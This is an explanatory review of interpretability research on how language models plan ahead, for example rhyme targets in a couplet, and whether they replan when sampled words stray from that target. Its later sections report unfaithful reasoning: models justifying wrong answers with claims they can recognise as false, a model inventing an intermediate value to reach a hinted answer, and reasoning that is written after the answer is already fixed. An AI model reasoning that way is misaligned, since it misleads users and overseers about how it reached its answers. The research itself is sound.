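# Replanning when sampled tokens depart from a language model's internal plan

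## How a model's text and its internal target can come apart

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a special character. At each step the network computes how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next. This procedure does not require the network to represent anything beyond the next token, but some models do. Partway through a poem, for example, a model's internal state can represent the word that will end the line several tokens before the model writes it. A *target* is a word, rhyme sound or idea that a model represents ahead of time.

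A model's text can stop matching its internal target when random sampling produces an unexpected word, a user rewrites part of the line, or a researcher alters the internal state directly. The model is *replanning* if it then forms a different target or takes a different route to the same one.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known example of an internal target, from a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written most of the line without representing an ending, then picked a word that rhymed with "grab it" and suited a line about carrots and hunger, or it could have represented "rabbit" before writing "His" and written the line to end with it. Lindsey and colleagues found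 representations of "rabbit" and a rival, "habit", at the line break before the second line. They tested these representations by suppressing them and by injecting others, such as "green".

The researchers took the most likely token at every step, so random sampling never pulled the line away from its target. The experiment therefore did not test how a randomly sampled word would have affected the model's plan to end on "rabbit". Answering that requires some knowledge of the model's internal mechanisms.

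### One generation step

The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*. Lindsey and colleagues describe two components, one that processes information within a single token position and another, *attention*, that moves information between positions. A *feature* is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one recognisable concept, such as rabbits. After the last layer, the network produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

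A separate procedure, the sampler, then draws one token from those probabilities. Its main setting is the *temperature*, T, which divides the scores before they are converted, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, these become roughly 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. Lower temperatures therefore favour the most probable token, and at T = 0 the sampler always takes it. Samplers often discard unlikely tokens as well. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) uses two common methods. One keeps only the 50 most probable tokens, and the other keeps the most probable tokens until they account for 95% of the total probability.

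The drawn token then joins the text and goes back into the network as input for the next step. In the sample code on Hugging Face's *Caching* documentation page, the network returns scores, one line of code outside the network picks a token, and the next line appends that token to the text. An unlikely word therefore appears because the sampler drew it despite the low probability the network gave it.

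A model's text can depart from its internal target even without random sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) discusses how models can give varying answers at temperature zero. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Because computers round, the order of additions can affect the last digit of a result. That order changes when a server handles several requests together, and the small difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

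### Why nothing rewrites the earlier positions

Attention works by matching. Each position produces a query, a key and a value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) gives an intuitive gloss: the query expresses what a token is looking for, the key what it offers, and the value is the content it contributes. For position i, the attention output is a weighted sum of values,

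output_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} w_ij · v_j,

where the weight w_ij grows with the match between the query at i and the key at j, and the weights sum to one.

The condition j ≤ i under the sum means that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the first layer, the result at position i therefore depends only on tokens 1 to i. The second layer mixes results from positions up to i, each of which depends only on tokens up to its own position, so the same holds there and in every later layer. The whole internal state at position i is a function of the first i tokens, and later tokens cannot change it.

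Engineers use this to avoid repeating computation. They store each layer's keys and values for past tokens in a key-value cache and reuse them at each step. Hugging Face explains that a token's representation "never changes with respect to future tokens" once the network has processed it. Some models use a sliding attention window, so old entries eventually drop out, and *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) proposes a design that periodically consolidates the cache. But in an ordinary model each new token only adds to the cache, and a couplet is much too short for a typical window to matter.

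Suppose the model's internal target at the line break is "rabbit", and after "His hunger" the sampler draws "vanished" instead of the likelier "was". This doesn't change the keys and values already computed at the line break, so they still encode "rabbit", and every later position can still read them.

Any replanning has to happen at the position of "vanished" or later, where the model can build a new target in its activations. Alternatively, later positions can produce queries that match the line break's key poorly, which shrinks the attention weight on the line break towards zero. The old target then stays in the cache but has almost no effect. Finding "rabbit" in the cache after a departure is therefore little evidence of whether the model has replanned, because it would be there either way.

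In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) provide evidence that models do use such old entries. They gave Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and asked it afterwards whether someone else had written the opening of its answer. After the model had finished answering, they overwrote the stored keys and values of the user's prompt with those from a prompt about haggis. The model then wrongly reported that it had not written the opening. The overwrite left the answer unchanged but altered an intention stored before the answer began, which the model was still using when it made its report.

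### Sampled words, edits and steering

A sampled word changes the text but not the model's earlier internal states. The "vanished" example shows the clearest mismatch between a stored target and the text.

An edit works differently, because the network must recompute everything from the edited token onward. Its effect therefore depends on where it falls relative to the *planning site*, the position at which changing the represented target changes what the model writes later. In this example, that position is the line break. If a user changes "vanished" to "faded" in the second line, the line break comes before the edit and its state doesn't change. If the user changes "grab it" to "pick it up" in the first line, the line break comes after the edit, so the network computes a new state for it. The old target is then gone, and the model plans again from the edited text, if it plans at all. Changing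 "carrot" to "turnip" is a less clear case, because the network also recomputes the line break but should arrive at the same rhyme sound, and perhaps at "rabbit" again.

The position whose internal state controls the coming rhyme varies between models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced the internal state at one position with the state from a run with a different rhyme, then checked whether the second line followed the new rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the swap worked at the line break, redirecting the rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer, although with only five pairs of prompts the uncertainty interval is wide, from 48% to 78%. The same swap had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those models continued to use the rhyme word at the end of the first line, even though a simple classifier could decode the coming rhyme from the line break, which shows that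 information can be present at a position without later computation using it. In such a model, an edit has to change the rhyme word or something before it to affect the coming rhyme.

*Steering* changes a model's internal state but leaves the existing text as it was. A researcher does this by adding to or subtracting from the activations while the model runs. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over first lines that end in one rhyme and subtracted the average for another rhyme. They multiplied the difference by 1.5, added it at a single token near the end of the first line, and let the model write the second line normally. The effect of this single change persists because the layers above it store altered keys and values, which later positions continue to read. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) introduces a related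 method that alters the stored keys and values directly.

Most direct experiments on planning are steering experiments, which change the model's target and observe the text it then writes. They don't show how a model responds when a stray word changes the text but leaves the target in place. A steered model has the new target from the start of the line, so it hasn't yet written any words in that line that conflict with it. A model that has just received the stray word "vanished" still has its old target, but the line no longer leads to it as smoothly.

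### A token carries no record of who chose it

It would be natural to suppose that a model at least registers whether a word was its own. It has no separate record of this. The description of generation in *Bottlenecked Transformers* fits in one line,

(memory_t, output_t) = f(memory_{t−1}, token_t),

and the function has no slot for the token's author. If "vanished" stands third in the second line, after the same words, then the network performs the same computation whether the sampler drew it at high temperature, a user typed it, or another model supplied it. Chat systems do mark whose turn it is, but they mark it with tokens, and a *prefill* (text that someone else places in the model's own turn, for the model to continue) sits behind the very same markers.

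The claim that identical text produces identical internal states needs a small correction for rounding. Computing a text afresh and computing it from stored keys and values are mathematically equivalent, but Chodavarapu and Xu found that in 16-bit arithmetic the two methods eventually produced different tokens in every pair of runs they compared, across three models. These differences disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic. Internal states for the same text may therefore differ in their last digits because the additions were done in a different order, but this doesn't mark the text as typed by a user. Steering is a more serious exception because it gives identical text different internal states for reasons other than rounding.

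A model can infer whether a token was its own or came from someone else. Its state just before a token contains a prediction of what should come next, so later computation can compare that prediction with the token that arrives. Asvin G. and Lindsey found internal directions that track how surprising the latest token was given the model's own prior predictions, and the haggis experiment points to a second source of evidence, comparison with an intention stored earlier. They leave the full mechanism open. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that style and formatting also serve as clues. All this evidence is circumstantial, so the inference has to fail in some cases. An improbable word from the model's own sampler is exactly as surprising as the same word from a user. If a user types the word the model was about to write, there is no trace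 that the user wrote it.

### Forward planning, backward planning and improvisation

Whether a departure disrupts anything depends on how the target was affecting the text. In *forward planning*, an early internal representation causes a particular later word or idea to appear. In *backward planning*, the represented target also shapes the words before it, so that they lead up to it. In the couplet, forward planning would account for "rabbit", and backward planning would account for "like a starving", which an animal can naturally follow.

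In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count an internal representation as a plan only if it causes later text. Being able to decode future tokens from a model's activations is not enough, since one could easily do this for a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and counting by twos takes no plan. Maar and colleagues define forward planning more loosely, as creating representations that encode properties of later tokens, and include causation in their definition of *successful* planning. The stricter definition is better here because a target that never influenced the text can hardly conflict with it.

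Hanna and Ameisen also show how one half can occur without the other. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may be present at "Texas" and cause the model to produce the final word. But "is" would probably have come next anyway, so the model has not worked backward from "Austin" to choose it. By contrast, in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", "an" is correct only because "accountant" follows it.

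In *improvisation*, the alternative to both, the model chooses the final word only when it is due, from cues already in the text. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) test for the difference by suppressing a feature for the future word at an early position and regenerating the text from the next token. They count the feature as planning only if the next token changes, at least one word in between changes, and the future word disappears. If the feature matters only just before the future word, they call it improvisation. A model that fixed its ending early but wrote the middle of the line independently of it would fail this demanding test, although it would meet Hanna and Ameisen's condition for forward planning. A finding of "no planning" therefore depends a good deal on the definition used.

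A model that improvises has no internal target, so the word "vanished" is just more context. At the end of the line, the model can still find a rhyme for "grab it". A well-rhymed line after a stray word is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the model kept a plan or made a new one.

### What can follow a departure

Suppose the model had a target, and the line now begins "His hunger vanished". (The endings here are invented.) The model might write "His hunger vanished like a startled rabbit". This is a form of *persistence*, because the original target still shapes the text, although the model reaches it by a different route. Or it might write "His hunger vanished, as was its habit". This is replacement if the target was the word "rabbit", but if the target was the rhyme sound, both lines kept it. Experimenters have to specify which kind of target they are measuring.

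Or the model might write "His hunger vanished by the afternoon", dropping the rhyme without replacing it with another particular target. *Abandonment* means that the original target stops shaping later text, whether or not another target replaces it.

Finally, the model may write the planned ending even though it no longer fits the sentence, as in "His hunger vanished a starving rabbit". Nainani and colleagues put nonsensical output after steering in a category they call "can't say" and leave it out of their figures. This is reasonable because strong steering may break the model's writing in general without revealing anything about its plans. With a sampled word, nobody has intervened on the activations, so a broken line would hint that the model kept its old target but didn't find a new way to reach it, unless the temperature was so high that further stray words broke the line.

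## The view that models rebuild the line around a new target

On the view that models rebuild the line, a model whose target changes from "rabbit" to "habit" chooses earlier words that "habit" can follow. It doesn't write "His hunger was like a starving" as before and then add "habit", which would make no sense there. The best-known evidence is Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a companion post for general readers, the team recalls originally setting out to show that the model did not plan ahead. They thought it improvised its rhymes, with one pathway favouring words that rhyme with "grab it" and another favouring words that make sense in the story. The model would then end the line with "rabbit" because it satisfied both.

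### How the researchers traced "rabbit"

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. Lindsey and colleagues trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network that approximates what the model's neurons compute using 30 million features, only a few of which are active on any given text.

Using these features in place of the neurons, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the output. They drew the results as an *attribution graph*, in which each node is a feature and each link is an estimated causal effect. They then removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand.

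They followed the links back from the final "rabbit" to the line break. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, fed into features for rhyme sounds such as "eet" and "it", and these fed into features for "rabbit" and "habit". Other features favoured words with the "ab" sound found in both words. The "rabbit" features at the line break then promoted features at the end of the second line that make the model more likely to write "rabbit".

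The graph describes the substitute network, which only approximates Claude. The researchers make up the difference with error terms they can't interpret. They also copy the attention weights from the original model without explaining them, so the graph can't show why later positions would stop attending to a stored target when the model replans.

Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in Claude itself. They settled the labels and groupings before measuring any effects. They trust changes in the model's output most, because their way of intervening guarantees some of the predicted effects on intermediate features. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the published cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist. The couplet can show that a model is able to plan a rhyme,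 but not how often it does.

### Changing the target at the line break

In the first interventions, the researchers kept the words of the second line the same. Suppressing or injecting features for planned words and rhyme sounds at the line break had a strong effect on the probabilities of possible last words. This is the closest the study comes to a conflict between text and target, because the model had written "His hunger was like a starving" with "rabbit" as its target, and the altered target still affected which word was likely to come next.

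The researchers then repeated the intervention at different tokens, each time suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green". It changed the last word only when they applied it at the line break. This counts against the simplest explanation of the results, that adding "green" to the activations just makes the model more likely to write "green". A general boost like that should have had some effect from other positions too.

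The same finding makes it harder to argue that models replan in the middle of a line, because any new target would have to form after the line break. In this couplet, the model made no apparent use of the "green" features when the researchers injected them anywhere but the line break. It might still represent a mid-line target with other features that this experiment didn't alter.

Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph, for the word "like", to find out whether the target also shaped earlier words. The "rabbit" features at the line break appeared there too and promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced this transition with one that suited "habit", an example of backward planning.

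Finally, the model wrote the whole second line afresh, with 500 samples per experiment. The structure of the line changed so that it could reach the new ending. For an ending that appears in half the samples, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the estimates are precise for this couplet, though they don't carry over to other poems.

The researchers sampled these lines at random, unlike the original completion, and used them to estimate how often each ending appeared. Some of the lines must have contained unlikely words. The frequencies don't show what the model did after those words, although the individual lines might.

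### Keeping the rhyme or giving it up

The line that ends in "habit" and the line that ends in "green" both follow a change of target, but they support different conclusions.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit", an alternative it already represented, without being given a replacement. The new line still rhymed with "grab it", and Anthropic describes the ending as sensible.

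Of these results, this one comes closest to replanning in the ordinary sense, but it is a modest form because the model had its second choice ready before the line began and didn't have to search for one. Lindsey and colleagues note that Haiku seems to hold alternative plans in parallel, as several active features, and that more complex plans can't all come from a fixed bank of features. It is still unclear how a model would find an ending if a stray word ruled out both "rabbit" and "habit".

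In the "green" experiment, the researchers supplied the new target themselves. They took the feature for "green" from a different poem, injected it at the line break and suppressed both of the model's own candidates. The model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. A model that was improvising should have found a rhyme, because the prompt still asked for a rhyming couplet and the first line still ended in "grab it".

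The "green" result is therefore strong evidence that the represented target controls the ending, but weaker evidence of good planning. The model built a line around "green", which a process that checked its target against the task would have rejected.

Steering may also give a target more influence than it would normally have. In a separate experiment on antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to inject synonym features at six times their usual activation to change the model's answer. If the model had arrived at "green" without steering, it might have ended the line with a rhyming word instead.

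The two results suggest different outcomes for a line that goes off course. The "habit" result suggests that if a stray word made "rabbit" awkward, a nearby alternative could replace it. But in the "green" result, the target overrode even the rhyme, so the model might also keep a target that a stray word had made awkward.

### Twenty-five poems and a hare

Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

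Some of the published lines lead up to their new endings better than others. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where "meadow" and "verdant" both lead up to the last word. But a poem about a bot named Claude continued "Who loved to chat like a rabbit", where almost any noun would have fitted equally well. Both lines count as successes because the 70% figure measures only how lines end. Other researchers have since tested on open models whether the earlier words lead to the ending.

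The 30% of cases where the injection failed could be informative too. If the model kept its original rhyme, its own target withstood the injection. If it wrote nonsense, the injection probably just disrupted it. These outcomes would have very different implications for how firmly a model holds its target, but the overall success rate doesn't distinguish between them.

One of the displayed successes for "rabbit" doesn't contain the word. After a first line ending in "fall", the model wrote "Soft and slow like a timid hare". Rhyme can't explain the substitution, because neither "hare" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "fall". The feature may represent the animal, or a family of similar animals, and the model may choose the word only at the end of the line.

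Other results in the same paper make this plausible. Lindsey and colleagues found features in the model's middle layers that respond to the same concept in English, French and Chinese, so a feature need not stand for one particular word. But the line about the hare is a single sample, and steering is imprecise. The injected target could have been the word "rabbit", and the sampler could have happened to draw "hare" because it is a close neighbour.

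The distinction affects how an experimenter should score a disrupted line. If the target is an idea, a line that ends in "hare" still reaches it, and an experimenter who counts only lines ending in "rabbit" would wrongly conclude that the model had abandoned its target. An idea also gives the model more ways to finish. In the carrot couplet, however, the idea of a rabbit would not be enough, because "hare" and "bunny" don't rhyme with "grab it". The model has to represent the sound as well, which fits the graph, where rhyme features feed into the candidate words.

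It is also unclear how often the model forms a target without help. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or that the model may not always plan. The 70% success rate doesn't settle this, because it shows only that the model will usually follow a target once it has one. In some of the 25 poems, the model might have improvised if it hadn't been given one.

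### The claim of adaptive flexibility

In the companion post, Anthropic drew the broad conclusion that the couplet experiments show "adaptive flexibility", meaning that "Claude can modify its approach when the intended outcome changes".

This view describes the experiments fairly. When the intended outcome changed, the model wrote a different line. But the outcome changed because researchers steered the model before the second line began. The experiments don't test what happens when a stray word changes the text instead, though the word "flexibility" could easily describe both cases.

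A reasonable argument for extending the claim is that the model computes each word by the same procedure, whether or not the text so far contains an unexpected word. If the target can lead the model to write "like" in an ordinary line, it could also lead the model to a useful next word in a line that has departed from the plan.

However, a model at the start of a line has many ways to reach "habit". After three unsuitable words, it may have few left, or none that are grammatical. So a model that can plan a line from the start may not be able to repair one halfway through, and the repair may depend on first detecting that the old plan no longer works.

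Lindsey and colleagues describe one case in which text alone supplied the target. They gave Claude a maths problem it couldn't easily solve, involving the cosine of a large number, along with a hint about the answer. The model worked backward from the hinted answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it. Backward planning can therefore occur outside poetry and without steering. But the hint was in the prompt, so here too the model had its target before it wrote anything.

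### Repeating the experiment on newer Claude models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers can't run these interventions on it. Some have used open models instead. Nainani and colleagues found that Google's small Gemma-2-2B improvised its answer to the same carrot prompt. Anthropic researchers have tried versions of the experiment on two newer Claude models.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) revisits the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description at the line break repeatedly mentioned "rabbit" and "habit", and Anthropic presented this as showing that Opus 4.6 plans its rhyme ahead of time. These descriptions also contain invented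 details, such as lines of verse that are not in the prompt, so the researchers needed a causal test.

They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version and took the difference, Δ, as a steering direction. At the line break they replaced the activation h with

h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the push. At α = 0.5, for example, the added vector is half as long as the original activation. From that strength upward, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common, in roughly equal numbers. Neither rhymes with "grab it", so this repeats the "green" result, in which the supplied word overrides the rhyme.

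The repeat gave messier results than the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a success rate of roughly 50%, and some of the lines were incoherent. One ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", which includes both of the supplied words and then runs on. The researchers conclude that their edit didn't produce a fully coherent alternative plan. Even the cleaner example, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", shows little rebuilding. It keeps the frame of the original line and changes "starving" to "ferocious", although a starving mouse would have made sense.

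Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the whole activation at the line break with one rebuilt from the edited description. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning, this consistently produced "mouse", but in Opus 4.6 it changed nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 may hold the plan at a different layer or spread it over several tokens, or that the rebuilt activation was too inaccurate. If the plan is spread over several tokens, changing one leaves parts of the old target in place, and the broken lines could come from a conflict between the old and new targets.

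Gurnee and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each single-token word in the vocabulary, they estimated the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to write that word, immediately or later. They did this by measuring how small changes at one position affect the final layer at that position and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. The averaging separates a general readiness to write a word from the use of that word in one text.

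The researchers gave the model the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the direction for "fight" was active, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". They then exchanged the strengths of "fight" and "light". If c_fight and c_light are the strengths of the two words in an activation h, and v_fight and v_light are their directions, the exchange is

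h′ = h + (c_fight − c_light)(v_light − v_fight).

If "fight" has a strength of 5 and "light" a strength of 1, for instance, the exchange swaps those values and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. After the exchange, the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". Like the change from "rabbit" to "habit", this replaces the final word but keeps the rhyme. The model also changed the preceding word from "coming" to "morning" to suit the new ending, an adjustment that the mouse example doesn't clearly show.

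A swap of this kind doesn't always redirect the text. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was working on a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A concept can evidently be active without controlling what the model writes, so the change to "morning light" was not guaranteed.

The researchers also tested the model without these representations. At each position, over a range of layers, they removed the ten most active word directions, except those for words the model was already likely to write next. Sonnet 4.5's scores for writing sonnets fell well below those of the smaller, unmodified Haiku 4.5. Its translation and summarisation also got worse, so the result is compatible with planned rhymes but doesn't isolate their effect.

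Anthropic's summary post *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says that swapping the planned rhyme changes the whole line. But in the single published couplet, only the last two words differ, and "Prepared to face the" is the same in both versions. The researchers' larger test of swapping used factual questions, and the swap produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5.

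The swap also covered every token position, whereas Lindsey and colleagues could redirect Haiku by intervening only at the line break. When Sonnet 4.5 was about to write "morning", the "light" direction was already stronger at that position, and "morning" goes naturally with "light". The word may have come from this local association, without any plan stored at the start of the line.

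## The view that an early commitment persists

A model may keep its target unless someone replaces it from outside. On this view, when a stray word turns the line into "His hunger vanished", the model still ends it with "rabbit", even if "rabbit" has become a poor ending.

Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) makes the strongest claim of this kind. He uses "prolepsis" for a pattern in which a network settles on an output early, particular *attention heads* (the parallel parts of each layer's attention) sustain the choice, and no later layer corrects it, even when it is wrong. He reports the pattern in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B, with 26 layers, and Llama 3.2 1B, with 16. The study first appeared in April 2026, and in July, after conference reviews and further experiments, he issued a revision with six corrections, some of which change what the results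 can support.

### A word injected at one position

Jacopin gave Gemma a four-line poem whose third line ends in "about" and whose fourth line stops after "And found a hidden passage", just before the rhyming word. He suppressed the features for the "out" sound, injected a feature for "around" at one position at a time, and measured how likely "around" was to come next. The probability stayed near 5 in 100 million at every position except the last, where it rose to 0.457. In Llama, a similar sweep raised the probability of "that" to 0.777.

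The poem was a favourable case. In Gemma, the injected word's probability peaked at the last position in 95 of 136 combinations of poem and injected rhyme group. But it reached 10% in only nine of the 136 and stayed below one in a million in 98, so most of the peaks were far too small to change the text.

The most important correction is to the position of the intervention. Lindsey and colleagues steered Haiku at the line break, and Jacopin first presented his result as a replication of theirs. In the revision, he identifies his position as the last token of the prompt and reports that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in these models. He therefore replicated a sharp peak at a single position, but not planning at the line break.

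This weakens the result considerably. In Haiku, the line break comes a whole line before "rabbit", but in Gemma's poem the last position is where the network computes the next word. "Around" was therefore only one token away, and a model that improvised its rhymes could show the same peak. The choice of features also makes the peak less surprising. Jacopin looked for features whose output vectors closely matched the vector for a particular word, and the "around" feature acts from layer 22 onward. Adding that vector at the last position should directly raise the score of "around", whereas from any earlier position the effect would have to pass through attention in the few remaining layers.

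The other corrections are smaller. Jacopin no longer stands by an exploratory analysis that read activations from the wrong point in the network, though none of his causal results relied on it. He relabelled numbers that had mixed individual results with the best results from a sweep, corrected three citations, and distinguished his use of "prolepsis" from its older meanings. He also dropped a claim to be first. He had written that only transcoder features could reveal planning, but Maar and colleagues had shifted rhymes with a simple difference of averages, so he now claims only that the six other methods he tried did not reveal it. He now presents his proposal that commitment needs more than 16 layers as a hypothesis, because it rests on two models that also differ in training data and design.

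### Whether later layers could have reversed it

To find out how the choice reaches the output, Jacopin measured how steering changed the attention of all 208 heads in Gemma. The largest change was in a layer 21 head, whose attention weight on position 23 fell from 0.316 to 0.270. He interprets this as the head dropping the original rhyme while other heads pick up the new one.

These figures come from a single prompt, and they measure a change in attention, not how disabling the head affects the rhyme. The position is also puzzling, because position 23 appears to be the word "about" in the example poem, whereas the sweep found that steering worked only at position 31, the last one. No head is needed to carry a word to the last position if the word was injected there.

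The claim that nothing reverses the choice depends mainly on a direct test. Jacopin injected "around" from layer 22 and then injected a rival, "back", in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength. The probability of "back" reached only about 1 in 70,000, and that of "around" rose slightly, from 0.457 to 0.509. He concludes that the commitment is irrevocable.

But the steering kept adding "around" in the same layers where the model could have made a correction. The test also lacked a control that injected "back" alone at those layers, so the "back" feature may be too weak there to produce its word under any conditions. Jacopin himself can't rule out that later layers in any network of this type tend to refine a strong prediction rather than reverse it.

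But in another of his experiments, Gemma rhymed in two of ten couplets normally and in eight when he skipped its last two layers. Those layers apparently push the output away from a rhyme that earlier layers favour, which is hard to reconcile with the view that no later layer corrects an early commitment. When he skipped the last four layers, the model never rhymed. He takes this as evidence that those four layers are needed for commitment, but a model that rhymes a fifth of the time would have about a one in nine chance of never rhyming in ten couplets.

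Jacopin reports the same pattern in factual recall. In Llama, he replaced the internal state at the subject of a sentence with the state for a different subject. This changed the answer in 22.5% of cases in the first four layers and in none of 596 cases in the last four. He concludes that the model's answer is irrevocable by layer 12. A simpler explanation is that attention has already copied the relevant information to the end of the sentence by then, so overwriting the original no longer matters. The answer might still change if someone altered the copy.

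### Later layers and later words

These tests of reversal all take place within a *forward pass*, one run through the layers that yields probabilities for one token. "No later layer corrects it" therefore refers to depth in the network, not time in the text. Even with "around" at a probability of 0.457, a sampler at temperature 1 would draw another word more than half the time. The experiment doesn't cover what the model would do after that word.

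A choice made in one pass can still affect later passes through the stored keys and values. In a poem, the line break would be a natural place to store a target, but it is inert in both of Jacopin's models. Nainani and colleagues also found that Gemma-2-2B wrote its ending to the carrot couplet without planning it in advance. So the study with the strongest claim about commitment may have tested models that have no early target for a stray word to disrupt.

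### Justifying an answer already written

Questions with right and wrong answers provide better evidence that an early commitment persists across tokens. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer in a single step, such as whether a number is prime. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. When that word was wrong, they went on to justify it. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and gave 13 and 745 as its factors.

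Zhang and colleagues then asked the models about the false claims in separate sessions. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The researchers used the term *snowballing* for making false claims that a model can identify as false, and attributed it to training that favours text consistent with what came before. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering greatly reduced wrong answers, but when GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its reasoning contained snowballed claims in about 95% of cases.

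*Snowballing* may occur even when the model isn't defending a position. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes it to association, in which words already in the context make related false continuations more likely. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) adds that late reasoning steps tend to attend to earlier wrong ones, which makes those errors harder to correct.

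Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested the effect on newer models, including GPT-OSS-120B and the reasoning model Qwen3.6-27B. They collected 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They cut each answer at the wrong fact, replaced it with the correct one, and had the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

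This is weak evidence that the models were freed from an early mistake, because inserting a *different* wrong fact worked about as well. When asked afresh, the models answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly, so the mistake wasn't suppressing answers they could otherwise have given. Selection may also explain part of the drop. The researchers chose original answers that contained an error followed by further claims, and almost any new continuation would tend to look better by comparison.

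None of the 111 original answers contained a correction. That suggests current models still build on early errors, although the way Sadi and colleagues chose the answers would have favoured those without a quick correction. They also asked about obscure facts that models mostly didn't have, whereas Zhang and colleagues used claims that models could check. The newer study therefore doesn't show whether current models still write claims they can recognise as false.

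In both studies, the written answer persists, not an internal target. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 70%, but the sampler draws "No" and the model goes on to justify "No". The model has then abandoned the answer it originally favoured to stay consistent with a randomly sampled word. Snowballing is thus some evidence that a sampled word that departs from an earlier target can override it.

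### Answers that form before the reasoning

An internal answer that exists before the reasoning begins is more like a planned rhyme. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such an answer in five small Gemma and Qwen models. They trained simple classifiers on the activations at the last token before the reasoning. On most tasks these predicted the final answer well, typically scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers did worst on logical deduction, where the models benefited most from reasoning.

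Steering along the direction a classifier had found often changed the answer, and the models sometimes invented facts to support the new one, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But the researchers applied the steering at every token after the prompt, so the experiment shows that the direction affects the answer, not that an answer formed once would persist without further steering.

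Their experiments on the text are more informative here. For each model and task, they replaced the reasoning in 50 correct responses with an ellipsis. In 18 of 20 model-task combinations, the answer changed no more than 20% of the time, so the model mostly didn't need its written reasoning. When they instead replaced it with reasoning containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time on a task about spotting anachronisms.

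This kind of departure suits the title question because the text changes while the state stored before it stays the same. The anachronism task is a good place to look for persistence, since the classifiers scored almost perfectly on it and the models gained little from reasoning. Even there, the original answer changed. But a whole misleading argument is much stronger than one odd word, so a target that changes in response to the argument might persist after the odd word.

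Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, found a more persistent answer when asking Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 85% to 100% of sampled responses under every condition, even when allowed to reason at length. Jo then used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to predict the recommendation before it appeared. Just before the answer, the second model predicted "walk" in 68% of the responses examined, compared with 17% on unrelated text.

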